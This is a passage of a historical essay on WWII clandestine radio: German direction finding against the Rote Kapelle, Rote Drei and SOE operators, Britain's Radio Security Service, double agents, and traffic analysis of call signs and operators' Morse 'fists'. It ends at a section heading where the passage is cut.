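One of the Berlin addresses led to Schulze-Boysen. The Gestapo watched him and his acquaintances and saw him meet Harnack at regular times. Flicke's second ASA Review article says that a misunderstanding then set off the arrests. A young man in the section that was deciphering the messages knew Schulze-Boysen and had to call off a sailing trip with him. He called from a colleague's telephone and left its number. When Schulze-Boysen rang back, the analyst who had deciphered the messages about him answered. The Germans thought Schulze-Boysen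 was testing how much they knew, so they decided to act at once. The CIA dates Schulze-Boysen's arrest to 30 August 1942 and Stöbe's to 12 September.

The sources disagree somewhat about who made the messages readable. The CIA says Wenzel's information about codes and enciphering let the Germans read almost all of Kent's old traffic, and it blames him for the fall of the Berlin groups. Flicke credits his own service's work on the captured scrap of paper. Wenzel had given technical help to Kent's network, so he may well have known something useful, and Flicke had an obvious reason to favour his colleagues. Both accounts may be partly right. In both, the Germans got the names from deciphered messages and prisoners, and they had the prisoners and the captured papers because direction finders had led them to two houses in Brussels.

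Kent's capture also depended on people talking. In August 1942 an arrested courier let slip that he had once been in Kent's home. This led the Germans to Kent's trading firm and to the woman he lived with, whose striking appearance helped them follow the couple to Marseilles.

### How reliable is Flicke?

Flicke's chronology of the first Brussels search is fairly well supported. The CIA history, which relies largely on statements by captured Soviet officers, dates the raid to the same night. The two accounts date the first interception two days apart, which suggests that the CIA did not simply copy Flicke.

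Flicke is less reliable on what happened after the arrests. He writes that Wenzel sent false messages to Moscow under German control for a full year and escaped in the summer of 1943. The CIA dates the escape to 17 November 1942, little more than three months after the false messages began. Flicke may have confused it with Trepper's escape, which Kopkow places in the summer of 1943. Flicke also dates Kent's arrest to October 1942, when it was actually in November, and Kent's visit to Geneva to the summer of 1940, while the CIA places him in Switzerland in March and April.

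Errors of a few months matter little to the overall story, but they do affect estimates of how long a transmitter survived. The dates of the Brussels search are fairly reliable because the CIA history supports them. Flicke is the main witness for the Swiss stations, so his account of them needs more caution.

### Three stations in Switzerland

From June 1941 German operators also followed three radio circuits between Switzerland and Moscow, which they called the Rote Drei, or "Red Three". Flicke, in ASA Review, writes that bearings placed two of the transmitters in Geneva and one in Lausanne. Kopkow lists one in Lausanne, one near Geneva and one on "Monte Bree", presumably Monte Brè, above Lugano, more than 200 km from Geneva. The Germans could not send direction-finding cars to check, as they could in Belgium, because Switzerland was neutral.

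The Germans sent agents instead, who by German accounts learned a great deal. Flicke gives street addresses for two of the stations and says that the Germans eventually knew all the operators. He says they also knew that the network's chief was Alexander Rado, a Hungarian who ran a press agency in Geneva. Kopkow claims that they recognised almost all the Soviet agents active in Switzerland. If this is right, the Germans had detected the stations, linked them to Moscow, located them at least roughly and identified the people involved. But they could not raid the houses, so the transmitters kept operating.

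The Germans therefore had no captured papers from these stations, and the messages stayed secret for much longer than those from Brussels. According to Flicke, the first clue came only in December 1942, when Kent admitted under arrest that he had once taken a cipher to Geneva. Flicke says the Germans could not read the traffic until the summer of 1944. The deciphered messages contained troop strengths, assembly areas and plans for the eastern front that could only have come from the highest levels of the German command. Kopkow recalled that the operations chief at army headquarters studied them and found 40 to 50% of the information useful.

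The Germans watched hundreds of people to find out who was supplying Rado. In December 1943 they brought special search detachments into the grounds of Hitler's headquarters, the army high command and the foreign ministry. By Flicke's dates, this was about six months before anyone could read the messages that revealed the leak, so either the Germans had read some of them earlier or one of his dates is wrong.

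After the attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944, search troops watched his headquarters for weeks and again found no suspicious radio link. Flicke is sure that none existed, because the information had reached Rado by "completely different, simpler ways". He does not say what these were, but the journal's editor notes that Flicke hints elsewhere in the manuscript that headquarters staff brought the material out themselves.

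## How many resistance radio operators did direction finding catch?

Direction finding led the Germans to two houses in Brussels, but they could only listen to the transmitters in Switzerland. Praun credits the Funkabwehr with roughly 410 direct arrests over the whole war: about 30 in 1941, 90 in 1942, 160 in 1943 and 130 in 1944. By "direct" he means arrests the service made using its own equipment, though civilian police helped with about a fifth of them. About 140 more arrests came indirectly from information its analysts had compiled.

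In addition to these 550 arrests, Praun reports at least 500 stations that the Germans located but never seized. He adds that they heard at least twice as many other suspected stations without identifying them.

A success rate calculated from these figures doesn't mean much, because Praun was counting different things. Dividing 550 arrests by the 1,050 arrests and located stations gives 52%. Adding 1,000 unidentified stations to the total lowers the rate to 27%, and counting only the direct arrests as successes lowers it to 20%.

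The number of arrests can exceed the number of stations caught. The first Brussels raid silenced one transmitter but led to at least four arrests. If every raid had led to four, Praun's 410 direct arrests would represent only about 100 transmitters. He also calls them "cases", so he may have counted some raids once and others by the number of people caught.

One operator could appear in the German records as several unidentified stations if he changed his call sign and frequencies or used several sets. Other operators don't appear at all, because no German listener reported them.

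### Stations the Germans could not raid

Praun's chart shows the stations that the Germans had "observed and plotted", but many of them were in places where the Germans could not simply send a car and make an arrest.

| Area | Stations |
|---|---|
| Partisans behind German lines in Russia | 140 |
| France: Paris 35, west 20, south 61 | 116 |
| France, in front of the German lines | 15 |
| Italy: north 25, south 8 | 33 |
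| Yugoslavia | 30 |
| Belgium | 27 |
| Netherlands | 22 |
| Poland | 20 |
| Greece | 20 |
| Norway | 17 |
| Romania | 12 |
| Hungary | 9 |
| Bulgaria | 9 |
| Czechoslovakia | 6 |
| Sardinia and Corsica | 5 |
| Denmark | 4 |
| Spain, Switzerland, Istanbul, Tiflis, Cairo and North Africa | 29 |

The rows add up to 514, while the chart gives a total of 509. The error is trivial, but it suggests that nobody checked the figures very carefully.

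The partisans and the last row together account for 169 stations, about a third of the total. According to R.S.S., finding a partisan transmitter rarely led to its capture because it usually stood in inaccessible country with an armed band around it. The German police company at Minsk had six sections trained for close-range searches but no vehicles for them, so it used the men as intercept operators. For stations like these, "located but never seized" is a poor measure of how good the direction finding was.

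The chart's date is also unclear. Praun says it shows the position at the end of 1943, but its heading is 1943–44, and it includes 15 American stations in front of the German lines in France, where there was no front until June 1944. Some of these 15 may well have belonged to the twelve American agents the Germans arrested in northern France at about that time. If his figure of 500 unseized stations comes from this chart, as its size suggests, it probably includes some stations that the Germans did seize. Adding it to the arrests would then count those stations twice.

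Praun writes that the Germans did not locate a single agent's station in Germany proper, despite constant searching around Berlin and Hitler's headquarters. This may mean that the searchers failed or that there was little to find. The leaks from Hitler's headquarters showed that secrets could leave Germany without a radio in the country.

Radio work could also lead to an arrest without direction finding. Praun tells of a Greek officer who landed from a submarine near Athens and tried to call the British control station in Cairo. Cairo did not answer, and the Germans replied in its place, gave him a new mission and promised that a submarine would pick him up. He and four companions boarded a German motor boat disguised as a submarine.

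### Twelve agents in the Low Countries

R.S.S. had no reliable total to compare with Praun's. Its German informants disagreed even about single countries. An officer from the security police headquarters said that the Funkabwehr had located no agents in Italy, while a man from one of its direction-finding platoons said that his unit alone had caught at least six in the north. For Greece, one member of the service gave a figure of six and another gave fourteen. R.S.S. thought that men from rival agencies belittled the Funkabwehr and that some Funkabwehr members exaggerated out of pride in their units.

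R.S.S. reports that about twelve agents were caught in the Netherlands and Belgium, most of them in late 1943 and 1944. This looks low beside Praun's total. The two countries had 49 of the 514 stations on his chart, so if the 410 direct arrests were distributed in the same way, about 39 took place there. The two figures are compatible if each captured agent led to the arrest of two other people, such as a lookout and the owner of the house. This is only a rough check, since the Germans did not search every country equally hard.

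The Funkabwehr circulated about seventy copies of a monthly report with details of the radio agents it had detected and captured. A complete run of those reports would be a much better guide than the recollections on which Praun mainly relied.

R.S.S. thought that most German searches had failed at least in part, but it called the record of the mobile units "not unimpressive". It also pointed out that the service was useful even when it caught nobody, because it kept the other security agencies informed of the size, rough location and growth of the Allied networks.

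In August 1942, the German security police led an expedition, Operation Donar, to shut down Allied agents' radio stations that direction finding had detected in unoccupied France. The Vichy government, which controlled the zone, formally consented. According to R.S.S., all the Order Police's mobile units in France took part, along with some from the Netherlands. They split into groups and divided the entire zone among them.

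The expedition reportedly located and closed about six stations. R.S.S. blamed the disappointing result partly on poor cover, since few of the searchers spoke French and their attempts at secrecy were ineffective. The Germans recalled them just before occupying the zone in November. If the search lasted from August until then, it closed about one station a fortnight. Praun's later chart shows 61 stations in southern France, more than anywhere except partisan territory in Russia.

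### What led the Germans to an operator?

Individual captures are a better way to judge what direction finding contributed. Yolande Beekman's is the clearest example of a capture that began with the operator's signals. She was a radio operator in France for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British service that sent agents and radio operators into occupied Europe. A neighbour quoted in the official history, *SOE in France* (Foot, 1966), said she transmitted from the same place at the same hour on the same three days of the week for months. The Germans detected her set in the winter of 1943–44 and eventually sent her to Dachau.

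Direction finding and poor security both played a part in Beekman's capture. She transmitted at fixed hours from the same address, which made her easier to find. Foot thinks she and the head of her circuit, or local network, probably judged it safer to keep a well-hidden set in a reliable house than to look for other houses. He also blames London for not giving its operators more varied timetables sooner.

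A prisoner's confession, rather than direction finding, apparently led to the arrest of an operator called Pierre in Rouen in March 1944. Foot reproduces a garbled telegram in which another SOE station told London that the Gestapo had probably arrested Claude Malraux, a member of the same circuit, that Pierre and a doctor were also under arrest, and that police had removed eighteen tons of arms. The sender believed that a captured section chief had given away addresses. He was more than 250 miles away and may have been wrong, but a confession would explain why the Germans found the doctor and the arms as well as Pierre, which bearings on Pierre's set would not.

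We often cannot tell whether direction finding led to an operator's capture. Léon Bar, another SOE operator, began to work through a backlog of messages, and the Germans soon captured him. They may have located him from his long transmissions, or an informer may have betrayed him.

In *The Clandestine Radio Operators* (2011), Jean-Louis Perquin discusses ten captured operators from F Section, the SOE section that ran Beekman's circuit. He attributes at least five of the arrests to carelessness or breaches of basic security. He thinks two more would not have happened if the operators had avoided cities where German direction-finding teams were based. Direction finding could have caught more than two of the ten, because staying on the air too long is a breach of security that matters only when direction finders are listening. Beekman would fit either category.

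According to Foot, half a dozen Germans in the Netherlands kept fourteen SOE transmitters sending to England by imitating the captured operators' styles of Morse. The Germans called this operation Nordpol ("North Pole"). R.S.S. says that German military intelligence supplied the messages and the Order Police enciphered and transmitted them.

### Was German direction finding overrated?

There is a good case that the danger from direction finding was exaggerated. The stories of a search completed in fifteen minutes were false, and even the large expedition of 1942 closed few stations. Some operators stayed on the air for a long time without trouble. In May 1943 an SOE agent named Beckers spent two hours at his set. Jacques Doneux, who operated in Belgium, writes in his memoir *They Arrived by Moonlight* that he went to La Hulpe, just outside Brussels, for long sessions. He thought it was fairly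 safe from direction finding, which suggests that the main danger came from cars based in the city.

Blaming direction finding also suited people on both sides. The Germans wanted to frighten agents off the air, and a resistance leader might rather blame an unseen machine than believe that a friend had talked. On this view, direction finders mostly caught the remaining operators of networks that informers and prisoners had already exposed.

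Direction finding was still important. Both Brussels raids depended on bearings, even though the Germans had informers in the network before the second. Praun's figures would also have to be almost entirely wrong for it to have been unimportant. Even if every raid produced four of his 410 direct arrests, the Germans would still have made about a hundred successful raids.

Foot quotes an SOE security officer as believing that the detection of radio operators caused more casualties than infiltrators did. In September 1943 the same officer wrote that a new signals plan was removing "one of the main causes of our casualties". His view is useful evidence because he was writing during the war and had access to reports from the field, but he was poorly placed to compare the two dangers. London had received the exaggerated reports of German direction finding, while a successful infiltrator would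 have escaped notice. *SOE wireless operators* says that SOE's French section learned only later how successfully the Germans were using captured radios in the Netherlands.

German direction finding was slow and missed many stations, as the sceptics say, but they underrate its importance. It was dangerous to anyone who transmitted often from the same place. Informers were a greater danger to a circuit whose members knew one another's names and addresses, since a single prisoner could expose people who had never used a radio.

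### Did an operator survive for six weeks?

*SOE wireless operators* also says that staff told volunteers for radio work they might survive six weeks, with a bit of luck. The figure's original source is unclear. It may have been a sincere warning or a way to discourage recruits who were not serious, but in either case it would not be a measured average.

If half of all operators were caught within six weeks, and the risk stayed the same afterwards, only a quarter would last twelve weeks and about 5% would last six months. Georges Bégué operated from unoccupied France for six months in 1941, and Beekman lasted for months despite breaking several rules. Yvonne Cormeau, who arrived in August 1943 as the operator for a circuit in the south-west, survived the war.

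Three cases are weak evidence, especially since survivors are more likely to tell their stories. Perquin's figures for F Section are a bigger problem for the claim. He counts ten captured operators and ninety others, but with a half-life of six weeks, at least nine in ten operators would be captured within six months. His numbers are suspiciously round, though, and ten captured is probably too few. The share captured also can't give a survival time by itself, because many operators may have served only a few weeks before the Allied armies arrived. To calculate a survival time, we would need the dates each operator started and stopped work, including those who stopped because they went home.

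Six weeks looks much too short as an average for SOE's operators in France, though it may have been realistic in a particular city during a bad period.

### The cost of staying hidden

Foot adds irregular times and varied wavelengths to the usual advice to transmit seldom, keep it short and move often. SOE was slow to enforce these precautions. It did not order a five-minute limit on transmissions until the winter of 1943–44, and the more flexible timetables that might have helped Beekman became normal only the following summer. Perquin says that by 1944 the average transmission lasted less than three minutes on any one frequency.

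A time limit reduced how much an operator could send. At an assumed speed of fifteen five-letter groups a minute, he could send 450 groups in half an hour but only 75 in five minutes, not counting time spent calling the home station or repeating letters it had missed. The 174-letter message about the Queen Mary would have taken about two and a half minutes, but half an hour's traffic would have needed six five-minute sessions. If he also moved each time, he would have had to find six places and either carry a set between them or hide several sets in advance. His circuit could avoid some of this by sending less.

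R.S.S. lists lookouts and escape routes chosen in advance among the precautions that gave the German searchers the most trouble. But a lookout had to know when the operator was transmitting, and the owner of each extra house he used had to know he was there. These precautions against direction finding therefore gave informers and interrogators more people to target.

SOE's security section wanted operators to do the opposite. According to campx.ca, its ideal operator did only radio work, saw the head of his circuit as little as possible and met very few of its other members. Most people would have found this extremely boring, and a bored operator might go out and take risks. Shorter transmissions made the problem worse, because operators had more free time and began to get involved in the circuit's other work.

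SOE found a way to send some messages without its operators having to transmit. In the summer of 1941 Bégué proposed that the BBC broadcast sentences whose meanings London and the agents had agreed beforehand. Foot gives examples that sounded like family greetings or nonsense, one of which announced a parachute drop that night. The agents needed only an ordinary receiver, so listening gave direction finders no signal to measure. But the broadcasts went only one way, and agents still had to use Morse or couriers to tell London anything it could not foresee.

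## How did Britain's Radio Security Service find German agents' traffic?

Before the war, Britain prepared for the kind of search that the Funkabwehr later carried out in occupied Europe. In 1938 MI5, the Security Service, feared that German agents would report from Britain by short-wave radio. It relied on three direction-finding stations built and run by the Post Office. That year its wireless expert, Lieutenant-Colonel Adrian Simpson, reported that a few fixed stations could miss an agent. According to Secret Listeners' *Origins of the Radio Security Service*, he thought short-wave signals would be very hard to intercept unless a receiver was within ten miles, close enough to pick up the ground wave.

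Putting a receiver within ten miles of every possible hiding place in England, Scotland and Wales would take at least 280 receivers, since each would cover about 314 of the roughly 88,000 square miles. Each operator could also listen to only a small part of the short-wave band at a time. According to Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 2)*, a post on an intelligence-history blog, Simpson wanted three fixed direction-finding stations, each with two mobile ones, and hand-held sets for searching from house to house. He also hoped to pick 50 or 60 listeners from the country's 4,000 licensed radio amateurs. So few listeners could not cover the country, but he expected the network to grow.

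### A log sheet's journey

R.S.S. began work in September 1939 under the War Office. The government had just closed down amateur radio stations and taken away their transmitters, but the amateurs still had their receivers and had learned from their hobby to pick faint Morse out of noise. Lord Sandhurst, an officer working for R.S.S., approached the president of the Radio Society of Great Britain, who began sounding out experienced members. MI5 checked each candidate against its records, and the local police visited him.

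Recruitment was slow at first, and R.S.S. had only about fifty volunteers by spring 1940. Wright, in *The Secret Listeners*, puts the eventual number at almost 1,500 amateurs and other Morse operators. Secret Listeners gives a total of about 1,700 over the whole war, though not all at once, because many left for the armed forces or for full-time work with R.S.S. The volunteers listened at home in their spare time and could not tell anyone what they were doing. Neighbours who heard Morse through the wall reported several of them as spies.

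A volunteer searched for signals that he could not recognise as ordinary military or commercial traffic. He might hear a station with a three-letter call sign whose operator chatted in amateurs' abbreviations and then sent groups of five letters, which no amateur was allowed to do. He wrote the date, time, frequency and what he had heard on a printed log sheet and posted it to R.S.S. At first the sheets went to Wormwood Scrubs, a London prison where MI5 and R.S.S. had offices in the cells, and later to "Box 25, Barnet", the postal address of Arkley View, a country house.

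There, analysts compared the sheet with what they already knew. They sent the enciphered messages to the codebreakers at Bletchley Park and posted the sheet back to the volunteer with a comment. "OK covered thanks" meant he could leave the station alone, while "Watch please" or "More please" meant he should keep following it. He learned from these comments what to look for, but never found out what the messages said.

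Box 25 received a thousand or more sheets a day from volunteers and full-time operators, according to Secret Listeners' *The Radio Security Service Expands & Becomes Recognised*. Wright gives a peak of 10,000 pages in one day. Sending sheets by post worked because the stations R.S.S. cared about transmitted day after day, so a volunteer could hear them again after his sheet was returned. The post was much too slow for taking bearings on a signal that was still on the air.

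### Searching for the other end

The volunteers found few genuine spies and none of the radio beacons that MI5 had feared would guide German bombers. In the autumn of 1939, this could have meant either that there were no agents or that nobody was close enough to hear them. Officials at first blamed inefficient monitoring and the difficulty of picking up weak short-wave signals.

R.S.S. found a way round the difficulty in December, the month E. W. B. (Walter) Gill joined. Gill was an Oxford physicist who, according to Austin's *Wartime Wireless Intelligence and E.W.B. Gill*, had run wireless intelligence stations in the First World War. He wrote in a November 1940 report that "it takes two to make a wireless communication". If an agent in Britain could hear his control station, so could a listener in Britain, who did not need to be within ten miles of the agent. R.S.S. could therefore look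 for strong signals from Germany and work out whom the stations there were calling.

Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (full)* points out that the argument holds only if the agents had receivers. According to the blog, the Abwehr had given its agent Snow, whom MI5 controlled, only a transmitter, and most of the agents who landed in 1940 also had no receivers. A control station has no reason to call an agent who cannot hear it, so silence from Germany did not prove that Britain was free of agents.

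Later in the war Guy Liddell, MI5's head of counter-espionage, had a better reason for confidence, because the deciphered Abwehr messages mentioned no unknown agent in Britain. This check was also incomplete, because the Abwehr's Hamburg station, which ran some of the agents, passed their reports to Berlin by landline, which R.S.S. could not intercept. Gill's conclusion nevertheless seems to have been right.

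The volunteers had come across radio traffic linking Berlin, Hamburg, Vienna and Wiesbaden with German intelligence posts in occupied and neutral countries and on ships. This was far more valuable than finding a few spies, and the armed services' own intercept stations were reporting little or none of it. Wright suggests that the volunteers noticed the traffic partly because many of the German operators were former amateurs who chatted as amateurs do. In Oslo, by contrast, German listeners ignored a resistance transmitter because its procedure was unfamiliar.

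Wright treats the discovery as an accident, while the blog emphasises Gill's reasoning. Chance and reasoning probably both contributed. The volunteers logged the stations because they sounded odd, and Gill's argument gave R.S.S. a reason to follow foreign stations although its official job was to find transmitters in Britain.

### Who broke the first cipher?

Bletchley Park was too busy to look at the messages, so Gill and his assistant, the Oxford historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, tried to read them themselves. By late January 1940 they had solved the cipher and found that the messages belonged to the Abwehr. Austin credits Gill with solving it, while Secret Listeners credits both men. War and Son's *Before Bletchley the code breaking of RSS at Arkley View estate*, a medal dealer's page, says that Trevor-Roper solved it in the bath, but it also wrongly calls him a noted mathematician, so it is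 a poor authority for the details.

Trevor-Roper himself later called Gill "the real genius of the affair". Trevor-Roper was not known for flattering his colleagues, so this is good evidence that Gill was the leading figure, though it does not settle who solved the cipher. The two men may also have had help, since MI5 already had the codes the Abwehr had issued to Snow.

Bletchley Park then agreed to set up a section for Abwehr messages. According to The National Archives' *Government Code and Cypher School*, R.S.S. became responsible for German secret transmissions overseas in May 1940 and for enemy secret services' communications worldwide by the end of the year. From about December, Bletchley Park was regularly reading the hand ciphers used for most messages to and from the Abwehr's main offices. This helped MI5 run its double agents by showing which of their reports the Germans believed.

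The volunteers had found more traffic than they could follow in their spare time, since the Germans sent much of it while the volunteers were at work. In 1941 the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6) took over R.S.S., and Gill lost his post. From that autumn many volunteers became full-time operators at Hanslope Park, a country estate near Bletchley, where they could monitor the known stations round the clock. Most of those who stayed at home went back to searching for new stations.

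Nearly all these stations were in neutral or German-occupied countries, so R.S.S. could not raid them, just as the Germans could not raid the Rote Drei in Switzerland. By its own account, R.S.S. used almost all its resources to monitor them. The Funkabwehr also monitored some agents if it could read their messages, but its main aim was to find them and put them off the air.

### R.S.S. and the Funkabwehr compared

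The main comparison of the two services comes from R.S.S. itself, which judged in its 1946 study that most of the differences were in its own favour.

| | R.S.S. | Funkabwehr |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | One organisation with one headquarters | Two services with separate chains of command |
| Simultaneous bearings | Standard practice, with signals sent to the direction finders by telephone line | Mostly limited to the police network |
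| Mobile units | Few | Many times as many |
| Amateurs | A very large contribution to the search | A few members of the national amateur society, with no mention of them after 1942 |
| Results of mobile searches | Relatively more successes, by its own account | Some successes in every area, but probably many more failures |

The two services had roughly the same number of receivers, counting the volunteers' sets. R.S.S. also used statistical plotting, and its equipment was more standardised. The Germans had more direction-finding stations and better sites, because they could spread the stations across a continent.

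The differences in organisation are believable, since R.S.S. knew its own arrangements and learned about the German ones from German prisoners and papers. Its claim to have done better with mobile units is weaker, because the study gives no figures and R.S.S. had far fewer transmitters to find at home. Its searchers also had the support of the police and the public, while the Germans usually worked among people who wanted them to fail.

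Liddell had a much lower opinion of R.S.S.'s direction finding. In his diary for 27 May 1944, which Coldspur quotes, he described recent tests on two transmitters in England whose positions MI5 knew. The bearings from the fixed stations were 50 to 60 miles (roughly 80 to 100 km) out. The former German intercept men in Norway claimed 30 to 50 km for their long-range fixes. The figures are not quite comparable, because the British stations were trying to locate transmitters in their own country and could easily have been in the transmitters' skip zone.

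A week later, R.S.S. told MI5 that it had located an enemy agent in Ayrshire, Scotland, and sent its vans north. Two hours later, further bearings placed him in Austria. Liddell admitted that he knew nothing about wireless, and he was not a neutral judge, because MI5 resented losing influence over R.S.S. to SIS. Still, the test errors are more specific evidence than R.S.S.'s unsupported claim to have been more successful.

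### Why did nobody in Germany ask how the agents survived?

By 1944 several double agents controlled by MI5 were sending the Germans reports by radio. Tate had parachuted into Britain in 1940, and Garbo had made his first radio contact in 1943. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo spent two hours transmitting a single message. SOE had by then limited its own operators to five minutes on the air. The Germans were hunting those operators with direction finders, so they should have wondered why the British could not find Garbo. The Coldspur blog, drawing on years of research into this puzzle, reports few traces of German intelligence debating the question.

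One explanation is that the agents' handlers did not want to know whether the British controlled them. According to Johnny Jebsen, an Abwehr officer who knew about the British deception, the Abwehr's chief, Admiral Canaris, did not care if every agent in Britain was under enemy control, as long as he could report having agents there. We have this remark only at second hand, but other evidence points the same way. Berlin believed that Tate and the other agents of his group were working for the British. Major Boeckel, who had trained them, told his interrogators after the war that he had kept in touch with Tate despite warnings. The Paris handler of another double agent, Brutus, was also suspicious at one stage. The Abwehr kept using the agents despite these doubts.

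After the SS absorbed the Abwehr in the spring of 1944, the agents reported to officers who had not recruited them and had less reason to protect them. The blog suggests that these officers had neither the time nor the experience to examine the agents' reports properly. This may help explain why they believed Garbo in June, but not why the Abwehr had trusted Tate since 1940.

The Germans also had a technical reason to think that Garbo could escape detection. Soon after his first radio contact, the Abwehr told him how to imitate British Army call signs. According to the blog, this was poor cover for someone who stayed on the air for hours. But Liddell wrote in the same diary entry that R.S.S. would probably hear an agent who used normal Abwehr procedure, while its chances against one using British military procedure were "problematic". If the listeners took Garbo for an army station, a long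 message would not necessarily have made them suspicious, so the German advice was better than the blog suggests.

The Abwehr consulted the Funkabwehr when training agents to avoid direction finders. The Funkabwehr's own searches were slow and often fruitless, which may have made the agents' survival seem less strange. It is harder to explain how several agents could survive for so long on a crowded island where almost everyone was hostile to them.

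In February 1941 the *Daily Mirror* outlined the volunteer system in an article, "Spies tap Nazi code", which the Germans could have read. Wright calls this a highly unfortunate breach of security but does not report any German reaction.

MI5 expected the Germans to take bearings on its agents, so when it pretended in May 1944 that Tate had moved to Kent, it arranged for his signals to come from there. Yet it let Garbo send messages so long that a real agent would have been taking an enormous risk. The surviving files contain no explanation. Handwritten notes on some of the agents' papers refer to copies in a "Wireless Folder", but according to Coldspur the National Archives has never released such a folder.

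## What did analysts infer from call signs, schedules and an operator's hand?

The Abwehr told Garbo to imitate British Army call signs so that listeners would take him for part of a network they knew and could ignore. Analysts constantly sorted the stations they heard into networks, often without being able to read any messages. *Fundamentals of Traffic Analysis (Radio-Telegraph)* (1948), by the US Departments of the Army and the Air Force, taught them to work "from the outside looking in". They started with who called whom, when and on what frequency, and drew a diagram of the stations that probably served the same headquarters.

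### Six stations in a log

An invented log shows how this works. On a Monday an intercept operator writes down these contacts:

| Time | Frequency (kilocycles) | Caller | Station called | Message numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 5,010 | VKA | BMT | 301 |
| 06:20 | 4,990 | VKA | HOS | none |
| 06:40 | 5,000 | VKA | DRL | 302 |
| 07:15 | 6,350 | X7Q | J4N | 18, 19 |
| 20:00 | 5,000 | BMT | VKA | 47 |
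| 20:20 | 4,995 | HOS | VKA | 112 |
| 20:40 | 5,005 | DRL | VKA | 85 |

The analyst first sorts the contacts by frequency and procedure. The frequencies from 4,990 to 5,010 kilocycles are probably all one channel, because transmitters drifted. According to the American manual, a station assigned 4,650 kilocycles might turn up anywhere between 4,600 and 4,700. X7Q and J4N transmit well away from the channel around 5,000 kilocycles, and their call signs contain a digit. Suppose their operators also send each call sign twice, while the others send it three times. The six stations then fall into a group of four and a pair.

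Next the analyst matches calls to answers. Four stations could form six links, but only three links appear in the log, all with VKA. VKA calls the other three stations in turn every morning, and each sends it a message in the evening. VKA is therefore probably the control station to which the others report. In the pair, either station could be in charge.

The diagram is provisional. BMT and HOS may be in contact by telephone or on a frequency that nobody has monitored. An analyst could learn of this if BMT's operator told VKA that he couldn't talk at 15:00 because he had a schedule with HOS. The diagram may also include stations that do not exist. A listener who misses one dot hears a Morse H as an S, and can easily record one station as two.

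On Tuesday all the call signs have changed. On 5,000 kilocycles a station signing PEN calls GUC, ZIW and LAF. PEN must be the old VKA, because it calls the other three and its first message is number 303. GUC reports at 20:00, which was BMT's time, but its message is number 113 and HOS had reached 112, so GUC is the old HOS. ZIW reports at 20:20 with number 48, which follows BMT's 47, so ZIW is the old BMT. These two stations have swapped times, and an analyst who relied on the schedule alone would have confused them. LAF's message is number 86, so LAF is the old DRL.

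Other habits survive a change of call signs. An operator might mention his name in chat or always send his call sign four times when everyone else sends it three. The American instructors advised analysts to combine several such clues. They generally preferred these clues to direction finding, which was slower, more expensive and less accurate for this purpose.

Sometimes analysts could solve the system behind the call signs and predict the next ones. In one of the manual's examples, every call consists of two consecutive letters, then skips a letter to reach the third, as in ABD, BCE or CDF. There are 26 such calls if the alphabet starts again at A after Z. Two never appear, probably because operators could mistake them for standard procedure signals. Calls that one network uses on the same day are often six places apart in the list of the remaining 24, which suggests that the enemy wrote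 the list in four columns of six and read the calls off row by row. In the example, a week's log is enough to work out the system. If the enemy took call signs from a book containing thousands of them, analysts often needed a year or more of traffic to reconstruct the book.

An analyst who knows a station's normal volume can also look for changes in it. Suppose the station that signed HOS on Monday averages 1.5 messages an evening and then one evening sends nine. If messages came independently at that rate, nine or more would occur by chance about once in 36,000 evenings. Real messages come in bunches, so such an evening is less rare than that, but something has probably happened. The count does not show whether the cause was an attack, a move or a backlog from a transmitter that had been out of order for a week.

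### Mobilisation and troop movements

In late May 1938 German listeners were following Czechoslovak military radio, which they had long found easy to intercept. A key station in Prague, probably the War Ministry's, sent a short and unusual message. The other stations immediately changed their frequencies and call signs and regrouped into new networks. According to Praun, the intercept company on duty reported within two and a half hours that Czechoslovakia was mobilising. Simple radio networks appeared along the border over the next few days. When they disappeared and the old pattern returned, the Germans reported that Prague had presumably cancelled the order.

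In September the Czechs did the same again. The border networks came back on the same frequencies with almost the same call signs, and this time the news reached Berlin within minutes.

New call signs are a precaution against eavesdroppers, but in May the sudden change helped reveal the mobilisation. Praun writes that the Germans took the Prague message for a mobilisation order because of the political tension. In a quieter month, they might have taken the same changes for an exercise.

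After the Polish campaign of 1939, a German intercept company in Galicia tried to work out what Soviet forces were in eastern Poland. It did no codebreaking. It used bearings, procedure and the heavy traffic of numerous stations to conclude that there were many units in the area. It could tell whether a unit belonged to the army, the air force or the NKVD (the Soviet security service), which had its own radio technique. But the Soviets were regrouping for several months, and the company could not tell how the units were organized.

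The Germans learned this later from the content of messages. The company found it could hear Soviet stations in the Baltic states and Finland better than listeners further north could. Many of the messages were not in cipher and included unit numbers, officers' names and place names, so the Germans could follow a division from the Baltic to the Finnish front and back. When they could no longer hear a division at all, they assumed it had gone to the interior of the Soviet Union.

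Analysts could also draw conclusions when a network stopped transmitting. On 7 and 8 June 1940, all the non-Norwegian radio traffic the Germans had been following in northern Norway stopped, which confirmed that the Allies were leaving Narvik.

### The operator's hand

German U-boats did not use call signs in their transmissions, according to a US Navy history, *U-Boat Communications and U.S. Navy Communications Intelligence*. The Allies had to recognise a boat's operator or transmitter to know whether they had heard the same boat twice.

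An operator using a simple hand key makes dots and dashes by pressing it for shorter or longer times. A dash should last as long as three dots, but few people manage this exactly, and their deviations become habits. Listeners called an operator's personal style his "fist". Science News reports that Allied listeners learned to recognise German operators by their fists and tracked their units across Europe by taking bearings on their signals. *Chatter Patterns*, an article released by the US National Security Agency, describes considerable efforts to study these habits systematically.

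TINA was the code name for measuring an operator's "fist", or style of sending Morse, rather than judging it by ear. The name appears in the title of a British file from 1941–42 at The National Archives, *Use of RFP, R/E and TINA to gain information against enemy vessels*. RFP stands for radio fingerprinting, which identified the transmitter.

*Allied Analysis of Electronic Transmissions in WWII* (Proc, 2023) describes both methods. TINA recorded Morse with a pen on moving paper tape, and later with a camera on film. When the tape ran at 16 feet a minute, a dot lasting about 0.08 seconds was a quarter of an inch long. A textbook dash would be three-quarters of an inch long, but an operator who dragged his dashes might make them a full inch.

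The most consistent feature of an operator's hand was the ratio between the lengths of neighbouring dots and dashes in the longer characters. An operator who made the dash too long in D (dash-dot-dot) would almost certainly do the same in U (dot-dot-dash). In Britain, one member of the Women's Royal Naval Service read the lengths from the film and another plotted them on graph paper. The staff then compared the plot with earlier records by eye, so the result depended partly on how observant they were and how much they remembered.

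### The transmitter's signal

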